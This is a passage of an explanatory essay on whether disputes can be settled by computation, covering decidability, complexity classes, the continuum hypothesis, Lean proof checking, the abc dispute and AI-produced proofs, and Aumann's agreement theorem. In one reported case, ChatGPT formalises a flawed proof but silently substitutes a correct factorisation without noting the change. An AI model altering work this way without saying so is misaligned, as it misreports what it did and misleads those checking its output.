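Some whole classes of questions do have decision procedures, including everything that Leibniz's own logic could express. An argument about who is wise, pious and rich involves only eight kinds of person, from those who are all three to those who are none. Each kind either has members or has none, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible situations, and a clerk could check the argument in every one. In 1915 the German logician Leopold Löwenheim proved the general version, for arguments in first-order logic that mention only properties of things and no relations between them. Undecidability can arise once arguments include relations, such as driving or being earlier than, which Leibniz's incomplete notation could not express.

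Even with relations, a restricted subject may be decidable. In 1929 Mojżesz Presburger, a student in Warsaw, found a decision procedure for the arithmetic of whole numbers with addition but without multiplication. Suppose two postal clerks disagree about whether 3-cent and 5-cent stamps can make up every amount from 8 cents upwards. The claim is a sentence of Presburger's arithmetic:

for every x ≥ 8 there are y and z such that x = y + y + y + z + z + z + z + z

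The clerks could run his procedure, which eliminates "for every" and "there are" one at a time until only simple facts about particular numbers remain. This would show that the claim is true. They could also notice that 8, 9 and 10 cents all work and that adding 3-cent stamps then gives every larger amount.

Presburger arithmetic is consistent, complete and decidable (Rybalov, 2007, *Complexity of Presburger Arithmetic*). Its axioms prove or refute every sentence in their language, and Gödel's theorem does not apply to them because that language cannot express multiplication in general. Wolchover (2026), in *What Do Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems Truly Mean?*, puts the theorem in a common way, writing that no formal system of mathematics can ever be complete. Presburger arithmetic shows that this is false if taken literally.

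Alfred Tarski, Presburger's teacher, found a decision procedure for a richer theory, the algebra of the real numbers (all the points on a line) with both addition and multiplication. It generalizes a method taught in school. To determine whether some real number x satisfies ax² + bx + c = 0, where a is not zero, we can check whether b² − 4ac is at least zero instead of searching for x. Tarski extended this way of eliminating variables to every sentence of elementary algebra. Since pairs of numbers can represent points in the plane, and equations can describe lines and circles, his method also covers most of the geometry taught in school.

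The real numbers are easier than the whole numbers, even though the reals include the whole numbers, because Tarski's language cannot single out the whole numbers among the reals. A formula can express that a quantity lies between 2 and 4, but no formula means "x is a whole number", and without one nobody can encode the workings of a machine.

### The price of an answer

A decision procedure only has to finish in finitely many steps, and that number may be too large for the procedure to be useful. In *Super-Exponential Complexity of Presburger Arithmetic*, Fischer and Rabin (1974) proved that there is a constant c greater than zero such that, for every possible decision procedure for Presburger arithmetic and every sufficiently large n, some sentence of length n takes the procedure more than 2^(2^(cn)) steps.

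The size of c depends on the notation. Suppose, for illustration, that c is 0.1, the bound already applies to short sentences, and a computer performs a billion steps a second.

| Length of sentence | Steps in the worst case | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 50 symbols | 2³², about 4 billion | 4 seconds |
| 60 symbols | 2⁶⁴, about 2 × 10¹⁹ | 585 years |
| 70 symbols | 2¹²⁸, about 3 × 10³⁸ | 10²² years |

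Every ten extra symbols square the number of steps. A computer a million times faster would bring the 60-symbol sentence down to about five hours but would still need 10¹⁶ years for the 70-symbol one. These times are for the worst cases, and the sentence about stamps is not one of them. Fischer and Rabin also proved that the same bound holds for the length of the shortest proofs, for any complete set of axioms that are easy to recognise. So even a person who knew whether one of the worst sentences was true could not prove it to anyone else from such axioms, because nobody could live long enough to read the proof.

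Most practical questions take far less computation than this, and computer scientists classify them by how fast the number of steps grows with the size of the problem. For example, a college might have to fit 40 exams into eight sessions so that no student has two exams at once. The registrar can check a proposed timetable by looking at each pair of exams in the same session, and 40 exams make only 780 pairs in total. Checking a timetable belongs to the class P, which contains the problems a computer can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, such as n² or n³.

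Finding a timetable seems much harder. There are 8⁴⁰ ways to assign the exams, or about 10³⁶. The question "is there a timetable without clashes?" belongs to NP, the class of yes-or-no questions where every "yes" has evidence that a computer can check in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps is limited by a fixed power of the size of the problem. Basu and Sabin compare this to a Sudoku puzzle, which may take an hour to solve but seconds to check. A "no" may have no such evidence, so if the registrar announces that no timetable exists, the students may have no quick way to confirm it.

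Whether every problem in NP is also in P is an open question, perhaps the most famous in mathematics since the Riemann hypothesis was proved. In Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), the computer scientist Lance Fortnow explains that tens of thousands of these problems are equivalent, so a fast method for one would be a fast method for all. Fortnow believes that P and NP differ and does not expect to see a proof in his lifetime. In *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Aaronson (2026) is 96% confident that they differ, but thinks a proof could come at any time. The day before he wrote, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of a well-known algebraic analogue.

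The 4% reflects some real doubt. Many researchers used to assume that the hardest problems in NP need a number of steps that grows exponentially, but the two companies had recently refuted the standard version of this assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, and Aaronson had briefly lowered his figure from 97% to 95%. So the number of possible timetables is a poor guide to how long the best method would take. The practical stakes are also less clear than the mathematical ones. Computational Complexity points out that P could equal NP through a method too slow to use, or the two could differ while existing programs handle the cases people care about.

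In a 1956 letter to the mathematician John von Neumann, Gödel considered a machine that could find a proof of length n, if there is one, in roughly n or n² steps. Mathematicians, he wrote, could leave their yes-or-no questions to such a machine. Undecidability would not matter much, because a proof too long for the machine to find would also be too long for anyone to read. Such a machine is a more realistic version of Leibniz's hope than a solution to the *Entscheidungsproblem*, and no theorem has yet ruled it out.

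Board games raise harder questions still. In Hex, two players take turns placing stones on a grid of hexagons, and each tries to connect two opposite sides. Suppose spectators disagree about who can force a win from a position with 60 empty cells. Those cells can be filled in about 10⁸² different orders. But a computer could try the orders one at a time, erasing each line of play before starting the next, and would need to store at most 60 moves and some notes on its progress. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the question, however long it takes. Deciding who can force a win in Hex, when the board can be any size, is among the hardest problems in PSPACE. PSPACE also contains all of NP, since a computer can try out timetables one at a time, reusing the same memory.

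There seems to be no short piece of evidence that White wins at Hex, because White needs a good reply to everything Black might do. But a sceptic can play Black, and one game lasts at most 60 moves. "AI Safety via Debate" later used this fact. Fischer and Rabin's bound implies that Presburger arithmetic lies beyond even PSPACE, whether or not P equals NP.

### A dispute about axioms

None of this helps people who disagree about their premises, which can happen even in pure mathematics. The best-known case began in the 1870s with Georg Cantor, who compared infinite sets by pairing off their members. The set of whole numbers is the same size as the set of even numbers, because 1 pairs with 2, 2 with 4, 3 with 6 and so on. The set of real numbers is larger, because every attempt to pair them with the whole numbers leaves some real numbers out. Cantor conjectured that no set of real numbers has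 a size between these two, a claim known as the continuum hypothesis.

Mathematicians can derive nearly all of ordinary mathematics from ZFC, a standard list of axioms about sets. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Continuum Hypothesis* describes how they learned that ZFC does not settle Cantor's question. In 1938 Gödel showed that if ZFC is consistent, it stays consistent when the continuum hypothesis is added. In 1963 the American mathematician Paul Cohen showed the same for the hypothesis's negation. So if ZFC is consistent, no computer search will find a proof or refutation of the hypothesis from its axioms, because neither exists.

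Cohen and other pluralists thought this left nothing more to settle, because people can adopt either the hypothesis or its negation as an axiom, and neither choice is the correct one. Gödel thought instead that the axioms were too weak and that mathematicians should look for better ones. He proposed "large cardinal" axioms, which assert that extremely large infinite sets exist, and conjectured that they would answer Cantor's question. Over the next thirty years, these axioms settled many other questions that ZFC leaves open, but Azriel Levy, Robert Solovay and others proved that the standard large cardinal axioms cannot settle Cantor's question.

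The most ambitious successor to Gödel's program is W. Hugh Woodin's. Gödel had studied an axiom, V = L, that gives an orderly picture of all sets and makes the continuum hypothesis true. Woodin (2022), in *Strong Axioms of Infinity and the search for V*, rejects V = L as false because it limits which large cardinals can exist, but sees a real prospect of an ultimate version without that defect, which would also make the hypothesis true. A rival group favors "forcing axioms", which make the hypothesis false by adding another size of infinity. Scientific American's *Dispute over Infinity Divides Mathematicians* reports that supporters of Woodin's axiom expect it to bring order to the study of infinite sets, though it may have few consequences for traditional branches of mathematics. Woodin himself argued around 2000 that the hypothesis was false, but since about 2010 he has been building a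 case that it is true.

The philosopher and set theorist Joel David Hamkins thinks that all of them are looking for something that cannot exist. In *The set-theoretic multiverse* (2011), he argues that there are many equally real universes of sets, and that the hypothesis holds in some and fails in others. In what he calls the dream solution, someone finds an obviously true principle and proves that it implies the hypothesis or its negation. Hamkins argues that this can no longer work, because set theorists have spent decades working in both kinds of universe and can easily move from one kind to the other. If a principle ruled out one kind, they would take that as a reason to doubt that the principle was obviously true.

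Hamkins (2026) also argues that the present attitude to the continuum hypothesis is partly an accident. His talk at the University of Notre Dame, *How the continuum hypothesis could have been a fundamental axiom*, considers a thought experiment in which mathematicians make certain discoveries about the infinitely small quantities of Leibniz's calculus in a different order, and then come to regard the hypothesis as a basic axiom that they need for calculus.

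The existence of many universes does not by itself show that a question has no answer, though Hamkins is persuasive about the psychology of his colleagues. If ZFC is consistent, the sentence "ZFC is inconsistent" is true in some universes that satisfy all of ZFC's axioms, yet few people conclude that there is no fact about whether ZFC is consistent. According to Quanta Magazine's *How Many Numbers Exist?* (2021), most set theorists believe that the continuum has a definite size and that new axioms will reveal it. But they have been unable to agree on the axioms, and the case for each candidate rests on qualities such as orderliness and fruitfulness, which nobody knows how to combine into an overall judgment.

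The dispute is instructive because the parties disagree about little else. They share a formal language and rules of inference. Woodin, Hamkins and the supporters of forcing axioms can all accept the same proof that a given axiom implies the hypothesis, and a computer could check it. But they would still have to decide which premise to adopt, like the two officials who assign different values to a life.

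### Did Gödel and Turing refute Leibniz?

That common account is partly true. If Leibniz's method was meant to be one fixed list of axioms and one routine that always finishes, it could not have answered every question even about whole-number arithmetic.

These results bear on only two of the five requirements for settling a dispute by computation. Gödel's incompleteness theorem concerns the shared premises. People who have agreed on a list of axioms may meet a question that the list leaves open, and then they have to agree on another axiom or leave the question unsettled. Church and Turing's result concerns the procedure that has to finish in time. It rules out a general guarantee that a procedure will finish with an answer, although Fischer and Rabin's bound shows that such a guarantee can be nearly useless even where one exists. The results don't undermine the requirement of a common language,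 since their proofs all depend on the one Frege supplied for mathematics. Gödel's completeness theorem of 1929 supports Leibniz on agreed rules of inference, because it shows that the ordinary rules of first-order logic miss no valid inference. The remaining requirement is that the parties accept the outcome, which no theorem of logic could determine.

Historians can equally present Turing as Leibniz's heir. *The Alan Turing Internet Scrapbook* recommends a history by the logician Martin Davis whose subtitle describes a road from Leibniz to Turing. The universal machine is the device Leibniz lacked for carrying out rules.

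Undecidability was not the reason Leibniz failed to settle the disputes he took up. A decision procedure could have checked every syllogism in his case for Philip Wilhelm of Neuburg and exposed the missing premise at once, but the Polish nobles could still have rejected the premises he did state.

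## Have computers ended disputes among mathematicians?

Frege's rules let a machine check a proof without understanding it. In 1967, the Dutch mathematician Nicolaas de Bruijn created Automath, a program for this purpose. *Verification, Formalisation and Canonisation* (Hariharan, 2026) begins its history of proof assistants with Automath. A proof assistant is software in which people write proofs for a computer to check. The most popular one among mathematicians today is Lean, which Leonardo de Moura introduced at Microsoft in 2013.

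### How a proof assistant works

Suppose a student wants to prove that the sum of two even numbers is even. On paper this takes one line: if a = 2m and b = 2n, then a + b = 2(m + n). In Lean, the student first writes the statement in a formal language, where "a is even" is short for "there is a whole number m such that a = 2m", and then writes the proof. Other parts of the software fill in steps the student skipped, such as using the distributive law to take out the factor 2. The finished proof goes to the kernel, a fairly small program that contains only the axioms and the rules of logic. The kernel checks every step and rejects the proof if any step fails.

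It therefore doesn't matter where the proof came from. The student may have guessed, the software that filled in the steps may be full of bugs, or an AI model may have written the whole thing. Readers who want to know whether the theorem is true have to trust the kernel, the axioms and the statement, but they can ignore the proof, even if it is millions of lines long.

Few mathematicians would object to the axioms. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) cites a 1997 result that a close relative of Lean's logic can be translated into ZFC with some large cardinal axioms added. Bugs in the kernel, the program that checks proofs, are a more practical worry. Lean's developers published an account of one in August 2026. The usual precaution is to check the same proof with several independently written kernels.

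### Four colours and a pile of oranges

According to the four-colour theorem, four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two countries with a common border match. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken of the University of Illinois proved it in 1976, using more than 1,000 hours of computer time. If any map needed five colours, there would be a smallest such map. Appel and Haken argued, largely by hand, that this map would have to contain at least one of nearly 2,000 particular arrangements of countries. For each arrangement, they used the computer to show that the map could be shrunk, and that a four-colouring of the smaller map would yield one for the original. So there can be no smallest map that needs five colours, which means that no map needs five.

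Nobody could check the computer's part by hand, and few people wanted to check the hundreds of pages that Appel and Haken had worked out themselves. Four mathematicians tried in the 1990s but soon gave up and devised a simpler proof. It had 633 arrangements and still needed a computer. In 2005 Georges Gonthier of Microsoft Research completed a formal version of this simpler proof in the proof assistant Coq, now called Rocq. His version included a proof that the program for testing the arrangements was correct, so sceptics no longer had to trust that program.

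The Kepler conjecture, made in 1611, is that no packing of equal balls fills more of the space than a greengrocer's pyramid of oranges, which fills about 74%. Thomas Hales announced a proof in 1998 that came with about 3 gigabytes of programs and data. The *Annals of Mathematics* gave it to a panel of 12 referees. After several years they reported that they were 99% certain the proof was correct but could not certify all the computer calculations. The journal published the proof in 2005.

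Hales wanted more than 99% certainty, so in 2003 he started Flyspeck, a project to produce a formal proof. He and his collaborators finished it in August 2014. He estimates that the roughly 500,000 lines took about 20 person-years of work.

Both projects ended a real but mild doubt. Hardly anyone thought either theorem was false, or could point to a step that failed. The harder test for a proof assistant is a dispute in which good mathematicians say a proof is wrong and its author says they have misunderstood it.

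### The abc dispute

In 2012 Shinichi Mochizuki of Kyoto University posted about 500 pages that he said proved the abc conjecture, which had been open since 1985. The conjecture is about sums of two whole numbers with no common factor, such as 5 + 27 = 32. Multiplying the primes that divide any of these three numbers, using each prime only once, gives 2 × 3 × 5 = 30. The sum is larger than this product, which is unusual. According to the conjecture, for any fixed power above 1, such as 1.1, only finitely many sums are larger than their product raised to that power.

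Mochizuki's theory, known as IUT (inter-universal Teichmüller theory), uses many copies of the same mathematical objects and keeps them apart. In March 2018 the German mathematicians Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix travelled to Kyoto and argued with him for a week. They then wrote a report titled *Why abc is still a conjecture* (鹭羽, 2026, *Claude一口气连破8大世纪猜想，横扫数论界*). They objected to the proof of Corollary 3.12 in the third of Mochizuki's papers, where he compares measurements made in different copies of the number line and obtains the inequality he needs. Scholze and Stix argued that the comparison is meaningless until someone specifies how the copies correspond, and that once this is done consistently, the inequality gives no information. As a rough analogy, a plank may measure 3 in feet and 36 in inches, but we learn nothing about the plank from 36 being bigger than 3.

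Mochizuki replied that Scholze and Stix had got a trivial result because they had merged copies that must stay distinct in his argument. They thought that their simplifications left the essence of the argument intact. More discussion could not resolve this, because whenever the critics restated the argument clearly enough to refute it, Mochizuki could answer that it was no longer his. A Kyoto journal published Mochizuki's papers in 2021, but this changed few minds. *Report on the Current Situation Surrounding Inter-Universal Teichmüller Theory (IUT)* (Mochizuki, 2025) still had a section on the merging of copies, under the heading of mathematical misunderstandings.

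Lean seems well suited to this dispute because it accepts no comparison between two copies until somebody has defined the map between them, but somebody has to understand the argument before they can write it in Lean. A group at ZEN University in Japan has been trying to do so since 2023. According to the university's *Project LANA: Aiming for Computer Verification of IUT Theory* (2026), many of the group's members could not see how Corollary 3.12 follows from Theorem 3.11. They found no clear explanation of why two calculations of the same volume are "tautologically equivalent", as the argument requires. In July 2026 the group had still not decided whether the gap is in the proof or in its own understanding.

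Mochizuki has his own Lean project. *On the Formalization of IUT* (Mochizuki, 2026) presents Lean as a tool for communication as well as verification, and includes "skeletal" code for the step to Corollary 3.12. By early December 2026, neither project had announced a complete formal proof.

The ZEN group got stuck at the step Scholze and Stix had singled out, which is evidence for Scholze and Stix's objection but does not refute Mochizuki's proof. Hostility is an unlikely explanation, since the group's leader, Fumiharu Kato, had earlier written a popular book about Mochizuki's theory.

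On 7 December 2026 Levent Alpöge, the Anthropic mathematician who had proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude the month before, announced that he and a colleague had used Claude to prove the abc conjecture. Hunt (2026), in *Levent Alpöge*, reports that the release consists of 41 Lean files of statements, each with the placeholder "sorry" where the proof should be. Raw Story's *'The world will never be the same'* (2026) quotes the mathematician Daniel Litt, who expects the proofs to follow shortly. When they do, Lean can settle whether the conjecture is true, but a proof by another route would not settle the dispute in Kyoto over whether Mochizuki's argument proves it.

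### Proofs that arrive already checked

Flyspeck took so long because people had to write the formal proof by hand. In 2026 AI models took over much of this work. Anthropic's formal version of the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, announced in September, took 11 days and came to 13 million lines.

New theorems also began to appear with formal proofs. On 18 October OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, and a Lean version was ready the next day. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* calls such manuscripts "raw research data" and says the company asked outside experts to act as "shepherds" and organise groups to understand them. In November Alpöge and two other mathematicians, Tristan Buckmaster and Matei Coiculescu, relied heavily on AI to prove that solutions to the Euler equations, which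 describe frictionless fluid flow, can break down in finite time. *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, by the mathematician Tao (2026), notes that their paper is written for people to read and that the proof also exists in Lean.

Nobody could read Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis in the same way. It consists of 17 million lines of Lean, and Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, notes that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. Even so, the people who maintain Lean and its main library, Mathlib, certified it a day after its release. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists what they checked:

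- Mathlib already contained a statement of the hypothesis, which experts had vetted before anyone had a proof.
- Dozens of people compiled the code without errors.
- Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem Alpöge had proved was exactly Mathlib's statement.
- Several kernels, in different programming languages, accepted the proof. Two of them come with a formal proof that they cannot accept a false one, provided that set theory is sound.

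On the day Alpöge released his proof, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft proof of a more general version of the hypothesis. Alessandro Masullo had written the draft without AI. Torres reports that the mathematician Brian Conrad had already spent months on it, but that readers using AI models told Vakil about problems in it within about eight hours.

Mathematicians have argued a lot about these results, but mostly not about whether they are true. Tao ranked three AI-assisted proofs by how "digested" they were, putting the Euler proof first and the Riemann proof, which existed only in Lean, last. The Association for Human Mathematics condemned OpenAI's release of 722 manuscripts in October, complaining that "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done." Aaronson points out that the group speaks only for its own members, and imagines someone making the same complaint to the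 self-taught mathematician Ramanujan about his new identities. Whether the complaint is reasonable doesn't depend on whether the theorems are true.

### What a checked proof leaves open

A checked proof settles that the formal statement follows from the axioms, but people can still question whether that statement expresses what its author meant. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem, in which aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b and c when n is at least 3. This plausible-looking statement is false because Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. The mistake would soon come to light, since no one could prove the statement. A mistake that made a hard theorem easy to prove could go unnoticed, because the proof would pass the check.

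Checking a theorem's formal statement can itself take a lot of work. The company Axiom has a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose original proof fills thousands of journal pages. The statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard has yet to meet anyone who claims to have checked all the important ones. He also found that for about 38 of the 290 theorems OpenAI released with Lean code in October, the code does not state the paper's main result. OpenAI had never said it did, but a reader who saw "checked in Lean" beside the title could easily have assumed so.

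A formal proof may also differ from the written one it accompanies. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave ChatGPT a bad proof of a true statement, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof wrongly factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, where the original equals 1. When asked to put this argument into Lean, ChatGPT used the correct factors, (x + 1)(x − 1)², without noting the change. Lean accepted the result, although the written proof was still wrong.

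Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's work on the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. In September OpenAI had announced a proof that solutions to these equations can break down in finite time. One estimate in OpenAI's paper needs four extra derivatives of a function, but the corresponding Lean code needs five, so the code proves a weaker estimate. Bastounis and colleagues do not say that the paper is wrong, and they accept that the Lean code shows that the theorem is correct. They advise that the written argument go through the same peer review as any other. That seems right for anyone who hopes to learn from the argument or reuse its lemmas, but unnecessary for anyone who only wants to know whether the theorem holds.

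Lean cannot settle who deserves credit either. De Toffoli and Duede (2026) describe in *After Math* how the Navier-Stokes announcement started an argument about what the humans and the machines had each contributed. When Alpöge published his 41 files without proofs, one commentator compared him to Robert Hooke, who in 1676 published his law of springs as an anagram to claim it before explaining it. Alpöge said he was certain that Scholze and his collaborators had reached some of the results first. And if Corollary 3.12 is sound after all, Mochizuki will have proved the abc conjecture 14 years before Alpöge.

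### Why mathematics is the easiest case

Mathematics meets the five requirements better than any other field, partly because mathematicians have spent more than a century working on them. The common language is the most recent part. Mathlib contains over 100,000 definitions by more than 700 contributors, but when a dispute involves concepts that no one has formally defined, as with IUT, the kernel has nothing to check. Mathematicians hardly dispute the rules of inference. Time is less of a problem than undecidability might suggest, because a kernel only has to check a proof that someone has already found.

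Mathematicians also find it easier to accept a result. A bad proof may damage a mathematician's reputation, but nobody has to change their daily routine because the Riemann hypothesis is true. Mathematicians who disagree about a premise, such as the continuum hypothesis, can also state it as a condition of the theorem and leave the disagreement unresolved for as long as they like. The engineer and the commissioner could likewise agree that the bridge should stay open if a life is worth $14.2 million, but they would still have to decide whether to let traffic across it tomorrow.

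## Would ideal reasoners who share their opinions come to agree?

Lean can check a proof, but nobody can prove that a bridge will stand for another year. The engineer who puts the chance of collapse at 1 in 50 and the commissioner who puts it at 1 in 500 have to weigh evidence, and Leibniz never produced a method for doing that. A posthumous essay by the English clergyman Thomas Bayes supplied part of one in 1763. Bayes's rule determines how much a reasoner should change a probability after learning something new. It turns the prior, the probability before the evidence, into the posterior, the probability after it.

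Economists call someone who always follows the rule a Bayesian. Two Bayesians who have seen different evidence will usually have different posteriors. In 1976 the mathematician Robert Aumann proved that, under two conditions, they can't compare opinions, respect each other's abilities and still disagree.

### Aumann's theorem

*Agreeing to Disagree* (Aumann, 1976), a four-page article, proves that two people's posteriors are equal if two conditions hold. The first is a common prior, which means that the two people began with the same probabilities and differ only in what they have since learned. The second is that their posteriors are common knowledge, which means that each knows the other's posterior, each knows that the other knows it, and so on without end.

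The two people need to share only their opinions, not their evidence. In Aumann's illustration, they start out thinking that every possible bias of a coin is equally likely. One tosses it and gets heads, so her probability of heads on the next toss is 2/3. The other gets tails, so his is 1/3. If each knows that the other made a single toss, they can work out each other's result from these probabilities and settle on 1/2.

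Now suppose they each make four tosses, she gets three heads and he gets one, and neither knows how many tosses the other made. Their probabilities are again 2/3 and 1/3, but a probability of 2/3 could now come from one toss or many, so neither knows how much weight to give the other's number. Aumann's theorem implies that if they keep announcing their revised probabilities, the two numbers will eventually be equal.

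### How talking produces agreement

Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis proved in *We Can't Disagree Forever* (1982) that such a conversation ends after finitely many steps if each person can distinguish only finitely many situations. For example, suppose someone draws one of nine cards, numbered 1 to 9. Alice learns only whether the card is 1–3, 4–6 or 7–9. Bob learns only whether it is 1–4, 5–8 or 9. Each knows which groups the other can tell apart. They want the probability that the card is a 3 or a 4, and the card is in fact the 1.

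| Announcement | Speaker's reason | What the listener can infer |
|---|---|---|
| Alice: 1/3 | The card is 1, 2 or 3, and only the 3 counts | It is not 7, 8 or 9, or she would have said 0 |
| Bob: 1/2 | The card is 1, 2, 3 or 4, and two of these count | It is not 5 or 6, or he would have said 0 |
| Alice: 1/3 | The card is still 1, 2 or 3 | It is not 4, or she would now know that and say 1 |
| Bob: 1/3 | The card is 1, 2 or 3 | Nothing new |

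Alice changes Bob's mind by repeating her opinion of 1/3. Bob had already heard it when he said 1/2, but he did not know whether she would keep it after hearing his. Their opinions could still differ because they were not yet common knowledge. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis showed that one can construct conversations in which two people repeat the same conflicting numbers for as many rounds as one likes and then suddenly agree.

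The example also illustrates the idea of Aumann's proof. At the end, it is common knowledge that the card is 1, 2 or 3. In general, Alice's information divides the cards that common knowledge leaves possible into groups that she can tell apart. If it is common knowledge that she would announce p, then the cards that count make up a fraction p of every group, and so a fraction p of the whole set. The same reasoning with Bob's groups shows that this fraction is also q, the number he would announce, so p = q. The proof needs a common prior so that Alice and Bob give the cards the same weights.

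In this case they would also have reached 1/3 by telling each other everything they knew. But suppose that each of them privately tosses a fair coin, and the question is whether the coins match. Alice and Bob will both say 1/2, however many times they exchange opinions, even though they could answer the question by looking at both coins.

Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis proved that such cases are rare, in the sense that almost any small change to the prior removes them. If the coins land heads 51% of the time, Alice will say 51% when she has heads and 49% when she has tails, so Bob can infer which she has. But this requires Bob to treat a difference of two percentage points as exact information about her coin, which few real listeners could do.

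Agreement can also be a poor guide to action. *Computationally Efficient Collaborative Communication Via Regularity-Based Coarsening* (Bedaywi, Emmons and colleagues, 2026) constructs tasks in which two agents immediately agree on the best action and then get almost none of the available reward. They may get about 0.001 out of a possible 1 in a task they could do perfectly by exchanging 20 bits. Continuing to communicate until the agreement is certain to last helps somewhat, but in some tasks that takes longer than telling each other everything.

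### How long the conversation takes

Two people with a lifetime of different experience might need another lifetime to reach agreement. Scott Aaronson suspected as much when he began to study the question, and found in 2005 that he was wrong. Aaronson, in *The Complexity of Agreement*, asked how many messages Alice and Bob need before their estimates of some probability are within ε of each other, except in a fraction δ of cases. If they take turns announcing their current estimates, the answer is at most

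1 / (δε²)

messages, however much either of them knows. Aaronson's own example of a topic is whether unchecked global warming will raise sea levels by at least 30 centimetres by 2100. For Alice and Bob to come within 1/4 of each other with probability 3/4, both ε and δ are 1/4, and 64 messages are enough.

The proof tracks the average squared estimate. As people learn more, their estimates tend to spread out toward 0 and 1, which raises this average. While Alice and Bob still disagree by more than ε in at least a fraction δ of cases, every message raises the average by more than δε². The average can't exceed 1, so they can exchange at most 1/(δε²) such messages. Aaronson also showed that, instead of giving exact figures, the speakers can say only "high", "medium" or "low", relative to what an observer who had heard the whole conversation would expect. The limit on the number of messages is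 still proportional to 1/(δε²), although the constant in his proof, which he did not try to reduce, is 3,072.

These conversations are very unlike human ones, because hardly anyone enters an argument expecting to move the other person's estimate all the way to their own. Suppose Bob thinks there is a 5% chance that someone will build a useful quantum computer by 2050, and Alice tells him that she thinks it is 90%. If they are Bayesians with a common prior, she should expect him to go up to 90%. His new estimate might be 85% or 95%, depending on what else he knows, but her best guess of it is her own estimate.

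A count of messages does not include the computation each speaker does between messages. To interpret "1/3", Bob had to consider what Alice would have said for each of nine cards. If the disputed question depends on 100 yes-or-no facts, there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible situations, or about 10³⁰. Aaronson found a way to imitate the conversation by random sampling, so that an observer could not distinguish the speakers from perfect Bayesians. The computing time does not depend on the number of facts, but it is exponential in 1/(δ³ε⁶). Even for the loose agreement about sea levels, that expression is about 262,000, and Aaronson concedes that the procedure is not practical. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) lists efficient computation among the questions Aaronson left open, along with whether the estimate people agree on is close to the truth.

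### Do rational people have to start from the same place?

Aaronson concluded that the main obstacle to agreement must be the lack of a common prior. Aumann took the common prior assumption from the economist John Harsanyi, who held that people who have always had exactly the same information have no rational basis for different probabilities. Aumann admitted that his theorem might count as evidence against Harsanyi, since people who respect each other's opinions still disagree strongly. But he thought they might also disagree because they suspect each other of systematic bias.

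The economist Robin Hanson gives the fullest defence of common priors in a 2006 article on where priors come from. Suppose Alice is optimistic about bridges because she inherited a cheerful temperament, and Bob is pessimistic because he inherited a gloomy one. If Alice accepts that they got these temperaments by chance, regardless of the condition of any bridge, she must admit that she might have had Bob's prior and the bridge would have been no weaker. Hanson argues that she can rationally keep her prior only if she believes its origin was connected to the facts in a way that the origin of Bob's was not. On his account, then, two people who agree about where their priors came from must have the same priors.

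In a passage that Econlib quotes, Hanson and his colleague Tyler Cowen write that, according to well-known theory, honest disagreement is impossible. They mean disagreement between people who know each other's opinions and would believe the same things given the same information.

The economist Stephen Morris, among others, argued that because public disagreement among apparently rational people is common, a theory that rules it out probably rests on too strong an assumption. Bayes's rule requires consistency, and many different priors are consistent. For example, suppose a bridge has a square patch of hidden rust with sides of up to 2 metres. Two engineers who know nothing else could disagree about the probability that the sides are shorter than 1 metre without either making a mistake. One might spread her belief evenly over the possible lengths and give a probability of 1/2, while the other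 might spread his evenly over the possible areas, from 0 to 4 square metres, and give 1/4.

I think Hanson's argument gives both of them a good reason to be less attached to their priors, but it doesn't show which prior to adopt instead. They also need probabilities to judge where their priors came from, and they may disagree about those probabilities.

Two people with different priors can know each other's opinions completely, share all their evidence, follow Bayes's rule and still disagree. How much this matters depends on how much evidence there is. Suppose the engineer thinks there is a 1 in 50 chance that a beam is cracked, and the commissioner thinks it is 1 in 500. A test then gives a result that is ten times as likely if the beam is cracked. The engineer should now put the chance at 17% and the commissioner at only 2%. After a long series of tests whose combined results are 10,000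 times as likely if the beam is cracked, they should reach 99.5% and 95%. Their starting points hardly matter by then, provided they agree about what each test result means.

### What people do with the same evidence

Aumann mentions a suggestion by the psychologist Amos Tversky that real people may also fail to agree because they disregard information that is unpleasant or does not fit what they already think. Three years after Aumann's paper, Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper of Stanford University published the best-known experiment on this tendency.

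The experimenters recruited 48 undergraduates, half of whom supported the death penalty and half opposed it. Each student read about two invented studies of whether the death penalty deters murder. One compared murder rates in 14 states before and after they introduced the death penalty. The other compared ten pairs of neighbouring states, one with the death penalty and one without. For half of the students, the before-and-after study favoured deterrence and the comparison of neighbours counted against it. For the other half, the results were reversed.

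Students on both sides found the study that agreed with them better conducted and more convincing, whichever method it used. After reading the same mixed evidence, supporters said they were more in favour of the death penalty than at the start, and opponents said they were more against it. Psychologists call this belief polarisation.

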